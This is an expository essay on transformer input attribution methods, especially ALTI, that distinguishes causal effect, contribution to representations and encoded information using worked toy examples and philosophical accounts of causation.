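# Whether input attribution scores in transformers measure causal influence or informational contribution

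## How transformers combine tokens and what an attribution score reports

Input attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each piece of the input a number, called its attribution score, for its part in that output. In language models, the pieces are words or fragments of words. People usually view the scores as a heat map of the text, with stronger colour on the words that scored higher.

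In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) show such heat maps for a Yelp restaurant review that the language model BERT classified as negative. The reviewer got fast service but decided that "the food was not good" and went home with a stomach ache. The paper's attribution method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), gives high scores to the words about bad food and stomach aches. Ferrando and colleagues also show heat maps from two older methods and judge that these often miss the words that matter.

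Suppose that "aches" scored 0.3. (The figure is invented, since the paper shows only colours for this review.) ALTI's scores for a text add up to 1, and the review has about fifty words and punctuation marks, so 0.3 is about fifteen times an even share. ALTI calculates the scores from vectors that BERT computed in a single run on the whole review. It never runs BERT without "aches", so it doesn't directly test what most readers would probably take the score to mean, that BERT called the review negative largely because of this word and would have been less sure without it. To understand what the 0.3 could be a share of, one has to know what happens to a word inside the model.

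### Inside a transformer

BERT is a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and adds information about the token's position. In the original transformer, each vector had 512 numbers (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, each of which replaces every vector with a new one. The vector for a token position at a given layer is called the representation of that position.

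A transformer starts with the same vector for the word "it" in every sentence. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the pronoun refers to the chicken, but it would refer to the road if "tired" were replaced with "wide". The representation of "it" therefore has to include information from the surrounding words, which the transformer adds through attention.

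Attention works as follows. The layer multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix, which gives a query. It multiplies each vector that the position may draw on by a second matrix, which gives a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight for that token, and a function called softmax scales the weights so that they are positive and add up to 1. A third matrix turns each vector into a value, the material that the token passes on. The layer multiplies every value by its weight and adds up the results. For the position of "it", with made-up weights, the whole step looks like this:

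```
chicken     value  x 0.4 --+
road        value  x 0.3 --+
it          value  x 0.2 --+--> sum --> + old vector --> rescale --> new vector
other words values x 0.1 --+            for "it"                     for "it"
```

In practice, each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and the layer combines their outputs. The residual connection adds the old vector back in, so a token's earlier representation carries over directly and attention only adds to it. The rescaling step, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. BERT does this after the addition, as in the diagram, while most newer models do it before attention. A feedforward network then processes each position separately and adds its result. It takes nothing from other tokens, but because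 it is nonlinear, it can substantially change what attention has gathered.

Researchers call the fusing of several tokens into one representation context mixing, and its effects build up across layers. After one layer, the vector for "it" contains some information from "chicken". In the next layer, the vector for "tired" can take in information from "it", including some that came from "chicken". By the last layer, every representation combines information from several tokens.

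To produce an output, the model multiplies a final representation by one more matrix. The results are logits, which are raw scores for each possible output, and a softmax converts them to probabilities. A model that predicts the next word has a logit for every token in its vocabulary. For the Yelp review there are just two, negative and positive. A small classifier computes them from the final representation of a special marker at the start of the text, which stands for the whole review.

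A word can therefore affect the verdict in more than one way. Its value may become part of the marker's representation, or its key and query may change how much weight other words receive. In the second case, the word changes the mix of values in the representation without supplying much of that mix.

### Gradients, perturbation and context mixing

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the three main families of attribution methods for transformers.

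A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount. Gradient-based methods run the model forward once, then make a backward pass to compute this rate for every number in every token's input vector. They combine the rates into one score per token, often by taking the length of the vector of rates. A score computed this way has no sign, so it can't be used to distinguish support for "negative" from opposition to it. The least demanding version takes about as much computation as one training step. Its known weakness is saturation, where the output has levelled off and a small input change has no effect, although a large one still would. Integrated gradients, a popular remedy, averages the gradients over many points between a blank baseline and the real input. Each point needs its own gradient, and Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà used 100 points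 when they compared the method with ALTI.

A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input, which changes what the score measures. In a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products, the gradient for a feature is its coefficient, while gradient times input is the amount the feature added to the prediction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of black pixels, whose value is zero, so gradient times input is zero however large the coefficient. A black pixel added nothing to the prediction, but making it white could change the prediction a great deal. Neither score is wrong, but they disagree even in this model, which has no layers.

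Perturbation methods change the text and run the model again. The simplest version removes or masks one token and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If the probability of "negative" drops from 0.97 to 0.67 without "aches", the word scores 0.3. ALTI's 0.3 is a share, whereas this one is a difference between two probabilities, so it can be negative, and the scores of all the words need not add up to 1. The method takes one extra run per token, which means about fifty for the review and thousands for a long document. More elaborate versions such as LIME and SHAP remove many combinations of words and need more runs. A review with a missing or masked word is also unlike ordinary text, so the model may react to the gap itself.

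These two families are closely related. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for attribution, describes gradients as the limit of infinitesimally small perturbations. That limit is a little odd for text, because a word is either present or absent. Some recent methods combine the two approaches. *DeltaTrace* (2026) compares the original prompt with a version in which selected tokens are masked, then uses a reverse pass to divide the change in the model's score among those tokens. Each token's share can be positive or negative, and the shares add up to the total change.

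Context-mixing methods compute scores from how the model mixes token vectors, without perturbing the input or, in their basic form, taking gradients. The first approach was to use the attention weights directly. To cover several layers, attention rollout, proposed by Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema in 2020, multiplies the weight matrices of successive layers together. But attention weights don't reflect the length of the value vectors they multiply. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 10 adds a longer vector to the sum than a weight of 0.4 on one of length 1. Later methods therefore used the weighted vectors. One of these, ALTI, estimates each token's share from how close its vector is to the output of the attention block, then combines the layers by rollout.

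Attention-based scores are appealing because they need only the forward pass that the user already runs to get the answer. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, use attention weights to score every token of a prompt in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on a single processor thread, whereas a replacement experiment needs a forward pass for each token. It is less clear what the attention-based scores measure. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a paper on a gradient-based method, grants that they are efficient and intuitive but objects that they do not directly measure the causal influence of tokens on outputs. ALTI's scores also describe the final representation and leave out the classifier applied to it, so the heat maps for "negative" and "positive" would be identical. Perturbation and gradient-based methods require the user to pick an output first.

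### Importance, relevance, influence

These different quantities mostly go by the same names. In a footnote to the ALTI paper, Ferrando and colleagues state that they use "relevancies", "attributions" and "importances" interchangeably. In the main text, they describe attribution methods as ranking tokens by how they "impact" predictions, and write of tokens that "drive" the negative verdict. In the limitations section, however, they describe ALTI as measuring the amount of contextual information in each layer's representation. A word that drives a verdict makes a difference to it, but information from a word could be present in a vector even if the word made no difference.

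*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) found no consensus on what "attribution" means. For images alone, it lists papers that define a pixel's contribution as sensitivity, relevance, local influence or a Shapley value, which comes from a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. This assessment seems right. A gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes by definition, but the claim that it therefore measures importance needs a separate justification.

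Sometimes a score's label does not match how it is computed. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) combines several scores. It labels one as causal influence but computes it by tracing attention-weighted values through the layers, which is context mixing. It labels another "information contribution" but computes it by masking a token and measuring how much the model's prediction changes, which is an intervention. Swapping the two labels would describe the procedures better. The standard term "causal attention" adds to the confusion, because it means only that a position cannot read from later positions.

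Attribution methods can rank the same features differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of that disagreement may be noise, but the methods also compute different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method rests on choices its users rarely see, such as what to compare the input with. They distinguish attribution, which divides one prediction among its features, from a causal effect, which is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature. They consider confusing the two a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

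Readers tend to mistake attribution scores for measures of causal influence, and the field has encouraged them. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, note that papers promise to show which words were "important", "responsible" or "influential", and that people often take this to mean that changing a high-scoring word should change the output more than changing a low-scoring one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adopts this causal interpretation, under which removing a source that influenced the model to write something should make the model less likely to write it.

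Schuff and colleagues also tested how laypeople interpret a heat map. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences each, with colours assigned at random, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been to the model. The colour indicated the answer, but word length and sentence length also affected the ratings. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. The experiment measured how large people perceived a score to be. It did not test what they thought "important" meant, and the question did not define the word.

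In the Yelp review, "aches scored 0.3" could mean that BERT's output would have been different without the word, or only that the word's content made up a good part of the representation the classifier used. Either can be true without the other. "Nachos" may leave a clear trace in the final representation that the classifier doesn't use, because it only has to separate good reviews from bad ones. A word that leaves hardly any trace may still change the classification by redirecting attention among the other words. Removing a word and running the model again shows whether the output depends on it, at least for that particular removal. ALTI computes its scores entirely from contributions to the representation, so a high score is evidence that the word affected the output only if some further argument or measurement connects the two.

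## Causal effect, contribution and encoded information

A claim that BERT's output would have been different without the word "aches" is about causal effect. A claim about the word's share of the representation is about contribution, and a claim that the word's presence in the text can be detected from BERT's internal vectors is about encoded information. These claims are defined and tested differently.

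### Causal effect

A causal effect is the change in an outcome when someone sets a variable to a different value. A full description of one must specify the intervention, the outcome and what stays fixed. "The effect of 'aches'" specifies none of these. The intervention could mask the word, replace it with another such as "cheers", or delete it, and each may give a different answer. The outcome could be the probability of "negative", its logit or just the label, which would stay the same if the probability fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

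Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced a notation that distinguishes interventions from observations. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x, whatever value it would otherwise have had. The two can differ a lot for text, because certain words tend to occur together. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) give the example of a sentiment classifier applied to a news commentary about Donald Trump that contains adjectives such as "petty" and "vindictive". Even a strong correlation between politicians' names and the classifier's predictions wouldn't show whether the classifier responds to the names or to the adjectives that tend to accompany them.

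Finding out what would have happened otherwise is hard in most sciences but easy for a neural network, because anyone who has the model can set one component to a new value and recompute everything after it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) treats the network as a complete causal graph, in which components are nodes, connections are edges, and the whole graph fully explains how an input becomes an output. The result of changing a node is a fact about the model, not about what causes bad reviews.

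An input's measured effect depends on what stays fixed, because the input can affect the output by several routes. Let X be an input, M an intermediate value that equals X, and Y = 2X + 3M the output. When X is 1, Y is 5.

- Total effect: set X to 0 and let M follow. Y falls from 5 to 0, so the effect is 5.
- Direct effect: set X to 0 but keep M at 1. Y falls to 3, so the effect is 2.
- Indirect effect: keep X at 1 but set M to 0. Y falls to 2, so the effect is 3.

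Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total only because Y is a sum. If Y were X times M, all three effects would equal 1. In a transformer, X could be a word and M the attention weights. Changing the word while holding attention constant would then measure only the direct effect.

Researchers often measure indirect effects by activation patching. In Mueller's example, the model reads "The manager" and should continue with "is". The researcher runs the model on "The managers", stores one component's value, and pastes it into the run on "The manager". The resulting shift from "is" towards "are" is the indirect effect through that component.

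### Contribution

A contribution is a share in a sum. If a representation is the sum of several vectors, each vector is a contribution to it, and the same goes for the numbers that add up to a logit. Suppose that three words of the review add the following vectors to the final representation, and that the logit for "negative" is simply the first number of the total. (BERT's vectors have 768 numbers; two are enough here.)

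```
aches      ( 3, 0)
nachos     ( 0, 4)
service    (-1, 0)
------------------
total      ( 2, 4)     logit for "negative" = 2
```

"Nachos" contributes the longest vector but adds nothing to the logit. "Aches" adds 3 to the logit, which totals only 2 because "service" lowers it. A claim that a word contributed a lot therefore needs to specify what it contributed to.

Contributions describe a single run, but they are linked to causal effects. Subtracting the vector for "aches" from the total, while leaving the other two vectors unchanged, lowers the logit by exactly 3. The contribution to the logit is thus the direct effect of removing one term with the others held fixed. Deleting "aches" from the text is a different intervention, because the vectors for "nachos" and "service" would probably change too.

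*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods that split a logit into contributions. Transformers multiply as well as add, and there is no natural way to divide a product between its factors. For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 12, the result is 6. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), a method that passes the logit backward through the network, assigns all 6 to the value in its earlier version for transformers. A newer variant, AttnLRP, assigns 3 to each factor. Both splits add up to 6, and the choice between them is a convention because the run itself doesn't determine which is correct.

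### Encoded information

Encoded information is what someone could find out about an input from a representation. The usual measure is mutual information:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information is one bit if Z reveals the result and zero if Z has nothing to do with the coin. Mutual information only makes sense for a distribution of texts. For a single review whose words are known, H(X) is zero, so the representation has no uncertainty to reduce.

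Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, so researchers usually train a probe instead. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a representation. Good results on new texts show that a classifier of that kind can recover the property, but another kind of probe might still succeed where one does badly.

### Three cases

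Toy models with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1 are enough to pull these notions apart. Two of the cases below use the logical functions XOR and OR:

```
A   B   XOR   OR
0   0    0    0
0   1    1    1
1   0    1    1
1   1    0    1
```

In the XOR case, A and B are independent fair bits. Knowing A alone doesn't help predict the output, so the mutual information between A and the output is zero, and the same is true of B. Yet flipping A always flips the output. A probe given only the output could predict A no better than chance, but a probe given both the output and B could recover A exactly. Negation in language can work similarly. "Not" makes "good" negative and "bad" mildly positive. If "not good" and "not bad" are equally common in a set of texts, the word "not" could be useless for predicting sentiment, even though deleting it would reverse the sentiment of these phrases.

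The copy case is the opposite. A is a fair bit, B equals A throughout the data, and the model returns A without reading B. Since B always matches the output Y, their mutual information is one bit, the maximum. But changing B while holding A fixed does not change the output. In Pearl's notation, P(Y = 1 | B = 1) is 1, whereas P(Y = 1 | do(B = 1)) is 0.5. An input can therefore be highly correlated with a model's output even if the model never uses it.

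In the OR case, both inputs are 1. Setting either A or B to 0 leaves the output at 1, and the output changes only if both are set to 0. A researcher who removes one input at a time would conclude that neither has any effect. This could easily happen with the restaurant review, because it contains more than one complaint.

The Shapley value deals with the OR case by testing combinations. It starts with all inputs at a baseline, here 0, and restores them one at a time. Each input's Shapley value is the change in output when it is restored, averaged over all possible orders. If A is restored first, the output rises from 0 to 1, so A receives 1 and B receives 0. If B is first, B receives 1 and A receives 0. Each input's average is therefore 0.5. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) lists the properties that make this rule attractive: the values add up to the difference between the actual prediction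 and the baseline prediction, inputs with the same role receive the same value, and an input that never contributes receives zero.

An input with an attribution of zero may still affect the output. In XOR with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, whichever input is switched to 1 first raises the output to 1, and the other then lowers it back to 0. Each input's contribution averages zero over the two orders, although flipping either input would flip the output.

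Shapley values also depend on how the method fills in a missing input. In the copy case with A and B both at 1, if the method draws the missing input from its overall distribution, A receives 0.5, the gap between the average prediction and the actual one, and B receives 0. If the method draws only from cases that match the known inputs, each input receives 0.25, because knowing that B is 1 implies that A is 1, so B also appears to raise the prediction. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), some researchers welcome this credit for indirect influence, while others find it paradoxical that an input with no interventional effect should get any.

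Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for drawing from the overall distribution, because they think the other option confuses observing a value with setting it. They seem to be right if the question is what the model does with its inputs, since this model never reads B. As with masked words, the disadvantage is that random draws produce inputs unlike the data, such as A = 0 with B = 1, and a real network may react oddly to them.

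### Dependence and production

If a cause has to make a difference, then neither input in the OR case causes the output, which is hard to accept when nothing else was there to produce it. The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that "cause" covers two different relations. One is dependence, where the second event wouldn't have happened without the first. The other is production, where the first event helps to bring about the second. The two usually occur together, so people rarely notice the difference.

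In Hall's example of production without dependence, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws a split second earlier, and her rock shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway, so the shattering doesn't depend on her throw, even though her throw clearly produced it. Philosophers call this preemption. In the OR case nothing favours one input over the other, so Mueller's version, in which Suzy and Billy throw at the same time, is a closer match.

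Mueller notes that preemption occurs in language models, which contain backup components that take over when a researcher disables the component that normally does the job. It was less clear in 2024 whether large language models also contain symmetrically redundant components, because the effects of several components usually add up, so removing one makes at least some difference. Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as removing them where they are active. This works in the OR case, because if both inputs start at 0, setting either one to 1 changes the output.

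Dependence can also occur without production. Suppose Suzy is flying a bomber and Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. She completes her mission. The bombing depends on what Billy did, but the fight took place hundreds of miles away and had no physical effect on her plane. Hall calls this double prevention. Something similar can happen in attention, where a token that draws a lot of weight leaves less for the others. Even if its value vector is all zeros, it may take weight from another token that would otherwise have changed the output.

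Hall also proposes a definition of production, which he presents as speculative. It uses the idea of a minimally sufficient set, which is a set of events that would bring about an effect if nothing else were going on, and that has no smaller part that would do so. In the OR case there are two such sets, A alone and B alone, so the definition gives no immediate answer. Hall resolves this by looking for a simpler situation that contains the same process. When B is 0, A is the only minimally sufficient set, so A produces the output. The process that leads from A to the output is the same when B is 1, so A still counts as a producer. By the same reasoning, B does too, even though the output does not depend on either input individually.

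This suggests that contribution is one kind of causation and not a rival to it. An attention block adds up weighted vectors, so each vector helps to produce the sum. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, draws a similar distinction using a firing squad of eight, in which any one bullet would have been fatal. Every shooter contributed to the prisoner's death, but none made the difference between life and death. McDonnell's idea of a contribution is very permissive, however. If a dog barks while a window is breaking and slightly alters how it breaks, the bark counts too. Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, adds that causation doesn't come in degrees, although causes can contribute to different extents. A numerical contribution score would fit that view.

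Philosophers disagree about whether there are two kinds of causation. *Antipluralism PSA Draft* (2021), a reply to Hall, accepts only production and denies that dependence is a causal concept. Machine-learning researchers tend towards the opposite extreme. Mueller observes that when they call a method causal, they generally mean it uses counterfactual interventions. He also discusses an alternative closer to production, in which a cause passes on some conserved quantity, but it is unclear what that quantity would be in a transformer. In a footnote, he compares this alternative with work by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita that uses similarity between vectors to identify important components, and warns that similarity may not pick out the components that matter causally.

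For users of an attribution method, the choice of word matters less than their purpose. Hall imagines a poor player who only wants the team to win. The team will certainly win if the player sits out and will probably lose if the player joins in, though the player would then have helped produce any win. The sensible choice is to sit out, because dependence is the kind of causation that matters for decisions. It also matters to someone who wants to change a model's answer by editing the prompt. But someone who asks how the model put together the answer it did give may reasonably want to know about production.

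Hall concludes that what counts as production depends on the level of description. Hall's example is a neuron that fires only when two inputs fire. Seen from outside, both inputs produce the firing, but inside the neuron, one of them only blocks something that would have stopped the other. An attention block raises the same issue for contributions. Seen from outside, it combines words into a vector, but inside the block, some words supply content while others mainly change the weights.

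Something that contributes to one step also doesn't always contribute to the next. McDonnell discusses a case in which Suzy breaks her right wrist while skiing, writes a philosophy paper with her left hand and gets it published. The accident affected how she wrote the paper, and the paper had to exist to be published, but it would be absurd to say that the accident caused the publication. Similarly, the vector for "nachos" changed the representation, but only in a number that the logit doesn't depend on.

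### Recovering tokens from mixed representations

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured approximations of two easily confused quantities in BERT, a token's share of a representation and the amount of information the representation holds about that token. The results were far apart.

They first asked whether a vector deep inside the model still reveals which token it started from. They passed 408 texts (21,723 tokens) through BERT and trained a linear map from the vectors at each layer back to the original input vectors. For each vector, they then chose the token in the same text whose input vector was closest to the map's output. This method identified 93% of the tokens correctly at the last of the 12 layers.

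The task was easier than it may sound because the texts averaged 58 tokens, so the map had to choose from a few dozen candidates rather than BERT's whole vocabulary. The input vectors also included the token's position, which the map might have used to identify it. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, because earlier research found that BERT discards much of its positional information after the third layer.

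To measure mixing, they calculated how sensitive each vector was to small changes in every input token, and expressed each token's sensitivity as a share of the total. The median share for the token at the same position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The last figure is still about six times an even share, but it means that nearly 90% of the sensitivity was to other tokens. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the original one at 30% of positions. As the map failed for only 7% of tokens at the last layer, it must have recovered many tokens that no longer had the largest share. (Brunner and colleagues call these shares contributions, but they are relative gradients, not shares in a sum.)

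A word can contribute a tiny share of a vector and still be easy to detect in it. Suppose that "aches" adds 0.1 to one number in the vector that no other word affects, while the other words add hundreds to the rest. That one number is enough to determine with certainty whether "aches" was there. Conversely, inputs with a large share can be hard to recover. Context accounted for most of the sensitivity in BERT's later layers, but Brunner and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens were much harder to recover from a vector than its own token. A share of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that a tenth of the information about a word has survived, or that a tenth of the information in the vector is about that word.

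*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a much stronger result for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for models that generate text. In these models, different prompts almost always lead to different representations of the last token. Exceptions exist, but random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing one. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same representation in any model they tested.

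Nikolaou and colleagues then turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, which reconstructs a text one token at a time by trying candidates until one reproduces the stored vector. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's internal vectors, in 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions. The last vector alone would be enough in principle, but they left an efficient method for that to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that there is only one correct answer, but it is difficult to compute.

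If the last representation Z determines the whole prompt, then H(X | Z) is zero for every token X in the prompt, and the mutual information I(X; Z) equals H(X), which measures how unpredictable the token is. This value would be the same for a model that relied heavily on the token and for one that kept a faint trace of it and never used it. Ranking tokens by mutual information would therefore rank them by their unpredictability in the text, which doesn't depend on the model.

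Nikolaou and colleagues think that their theorem provides a sound foundation for probing. It does rule out missing information as an explanation for a probe's failure. But it also makes success less impressive, because the information was bound to be there and the probe can only show that it was easy to extract. In the example with three words, a probe could detect "nachos" perfectly from the second number, even though the logit depends only on the first. A probe may not even be detecting the word itself. Feder and colleagues point out that if someone deleted a politician's name from an article, a classifier could probably still identify the politician from the rest.

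To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and look at the output. Arras and colleagues describe probing as "correlational in nature" and point to amnesic probing, in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues remove a property such as part of speech from the representation and measure how the predictions change. Feder and colleagues train a second copy of BERT to forget a concept while retaining related ones, then compare the classifier's predictions with the two copies. If the predictions change and the procedure removed only the intended information, the model was using that information. If they stay the same, the model may have ignored the information or had it from another source, as in the OR case.

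## What closeness to a layer's output measures

ALTI estimates how much each token contributes to each new representation within a single layer, then combines the layers with rollout. To make the estimate, it uses exact algebra to split the new representation into one vector per token, then assumes that the vector closest to the whole representation contributed the most.

### Splitting the output into token vectors

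The algebra predates ALTI. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of an attention head as a sum with one term per token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, then did the same for BERT's whole attention block, which consists of the heads, the residual connection and layer normalisation. To compute the new vector y at one position, the block does the following:

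1. For each token j, every head computes a weighted value, and an output matrix restores it to the full 768 numbers. Adding up the results over the heads gives a vector u_j.
2. The residual connection adds the position's old vector, which goes into the u_j of the token at that position.
3. The block adds up all the u_j and a learned bias vector. Call the total u.
4. Layer normalisation turns u into y, using the mean of u's numbers, their standard deviation s, and a learned scale γ and shift.

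Only step 4 stands in the way of writing y as a sum. Subtracting the mean is no problem, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Standard deviations don't add up like this, but once the run is over, s is just a number, and one can divide each part by it separately:

```
y = T_1 + T_2 + ... + T_n + b

T_j = γ (u_j - mean(u_j)) / s
```

T_j is the transformed vector of token j, and b collects the biases. The equation is exact, just as 10/5 equals 6/5 + 4/5. But s depends on all the tokens, so T_j isn't what the block would have produced from token j alone. The attention weights inside u_j also come from the original run.

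In models that normalise before attention, each token's vector has its own standard deviation. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues derived the corresponding sum for these models in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), and Arras and colleagues adapted it to the Llama family.

### Scoring a vector by its length

Kobayashi and colleagues scored each token by the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of its vector. They reasoned that in a sum, "a larger vector contributes more to the output".

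Earlier researchers had found that BERT puts very large attention weights on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights did not affect its predictions of masked words. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by running 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT. The separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the products of the two were small. In this case, the lengths of the products agreed with the result of an intervention, while the attention weights were misleading.

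Including the rest of the block made an even bigger difference. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the length of the combined vector from all other tokens with that of the vector from the position's own token. In an average BERT attention block, context makes up 97.1% of the mixture when measured by attention weights alone, but 18.8% when measured by the lengths of the full transformed vectors, mainly because the residual connection carries over such a large vector.

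Lengths can't show whether vectors reinforce or cancel each other, though. Vectors of 5 and −5 are equally long and add up to nothing.

### Why ALTI uses distance

In the ALTI paper, Ferrando and colleagues gave two reasons for replacing norms. One is that norms ignore the direction of the transformed vectors. Their lengths would be enough only if the vectors all pointed the same way, because then the lengths would simply add up. They measured the angles in BERT and two related models and found that the transformed vectors pointed in widely varying directions, especially in the early layers, whereas the full representations were often nearly parallel.

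The other reason is that a few numbers in each representation are far larger than the rest, and squaring makes them dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found an extreme case in the language model XLNet, where one number averaged 180 in the last layer while the others averaged close to zero. In BERT's eleventh layer, leaving out one of the 768 numbers almost entirely changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar.

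Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual numbers to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The numbers that dominated similarity did not have a dominant effect on the predictions, although the mismatch was less drastic in BERT's final layer. This is a serious problem for any score based on the geometry of representations, because most of a vector's length can come from numbers that have little effect on the output.

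ALTI therefore uses the distance between T_j and y, and measures it by Manhattan length, which adds up the absolute sizes of the numbers without squaring them. With ||v|| for the Manhattan length of v, the formula is:

```
raw score of j  =  ||y|| - ||y - T_j||

ALTI share of j =  max(0, raw score of j)
                   / sum of max(0, raw score) over all tokens
```

The raw score is highest when T_j equals y. If the distance from T_j to y is greater than the length of y, the raw score is negative and ALTI clips it to zero.

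Manhattan length reduces the outlier problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose 767 of the numbers in y are 1 and the last is 1,000, and that token A supplied half of each ordinary number while token B supplied the other half plus the whole outlier. Each token's share would be 0.5 without the outlier, but the outlier lowers token A's share to about 0.01 by Euclidean norms and to 0.22 by ALTI.

An outlier of this size just meets the definition of a "massive activation" in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025), which requires a size above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Outlier sizes vary a lot across current models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

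Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, examined how later layers respond to these massive numbers in three Llama models and a Qwen3 model. They found that attention and feedforward blocks keep adding to the numbers but respond to them unusually weakly. They call this "read-blindness", which is a little strong, because on their measure the squared weights that the value matrices give to a typical massive number were still 28% to 43% of the average, even in the layer where they were lowest. Still, a distance counts a difference of 1 in a massive number the same as a difference of 1 anywhere else, even though later layers respond to it less.

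### The score as a fall in length

The ALTI paper bases its use of distance on the expectation that vectors closer to the output contribute more. It gives no derivation for this expectation, which is wrong as a general rule because, past a certain point, adding more to the output lowers the score. If the output y is the single number 1, a vector of 1 gets a raw score of 1, a vector of 1.5 gets 0.5, and a vector of 2 gets 0.

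A little algebra shows what the formula does measure. Because y is the sum of all the transformed vectors and the bias, y − T_j is the same sum with T_j left out:

```
y - T_j  =  all the other transformed vectors + b

||y|| - ||y - T_j||  =  length of the output with T_j
                        - length of the output without T_j
```

The raw score is thus exactly the amount by which the output gets shorter when someone subtracts T_j and leaves everything else as it was. This is a causal effect in the full sense. The intervention is removing one transformed vector, the outcome is the Manhattan length of y, and the other vectors, the attention weights and s stay fixed. ALTI needs no second run to compute it, because the block's output is a plain sum once those things are fixed. (Value Zeroing, a related method, does rerun the layer with a token's value set to zero.)

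The outcome, however, is the length of a representation, whereas readers of a heat map want to know about the prediction. The three-word example from the discussion of contribution shows how far apart these can be. Treat the total (2, 4) as the output of one attention block, with the first number as the logit for "negative":

| Word | Vector | Fall in length if removed | ALTI share | Change in logit if removed |
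|---|---|---|---|---|
| aches | (3, 0) | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0.2 | −3 |
| nachos | (0, 4) | 6 − 2 = 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| service | (−1, 0) | 6 − 7 = −1 | 0 | +1 |

ALTI gives "nachos" four times the share of "aches", although removing "nachos" leaves the logit unchanged.

The two measures are more alike than the table suggests. If no number in T_j is larger in magnitude than the matching number in y, ALTI's raw score is a sum of the magnitudes in T_j, each counted as positive if the number has the same sign as its counterpart in y and negative if it doesn't. The effect on a logit is also a sum over the numbers in T_j, but each one is multiplied by a weight that the model learned for that output. ALTI in effect replaces these weights with +1 or −1, according to the signs in y. The results will be similar if the numbers that matter to the classifier also make up most of the length, but the formula doesn't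 ensure this.

Length is also an odd outcome to choose, because transformers regularly reset it. Layer normalisation gives every vector the same Euclidean length, about 28 for BERT's 768 numbers, before applying the learned scale and shift. If someone removed a token's part before normalisation and let BERT recompute s, most of the fall in length could disappear. Newer models normalise each representation before the next block uses it, so doubling every number in the representation would double its length without changing what that block receives. A fall in length still gives some information about the block itself, because it shows that T_j supported the pattern of signs in y.

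Closeness is a weaker measure of encoded information. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, apply the same formula to Llama 2 and write that a smaller distance means more of a vector's "information" is in the sum. But if a separator added the same vector in every text, that vector could lie very close to the output y and get a high score while revealing nothing about the text.

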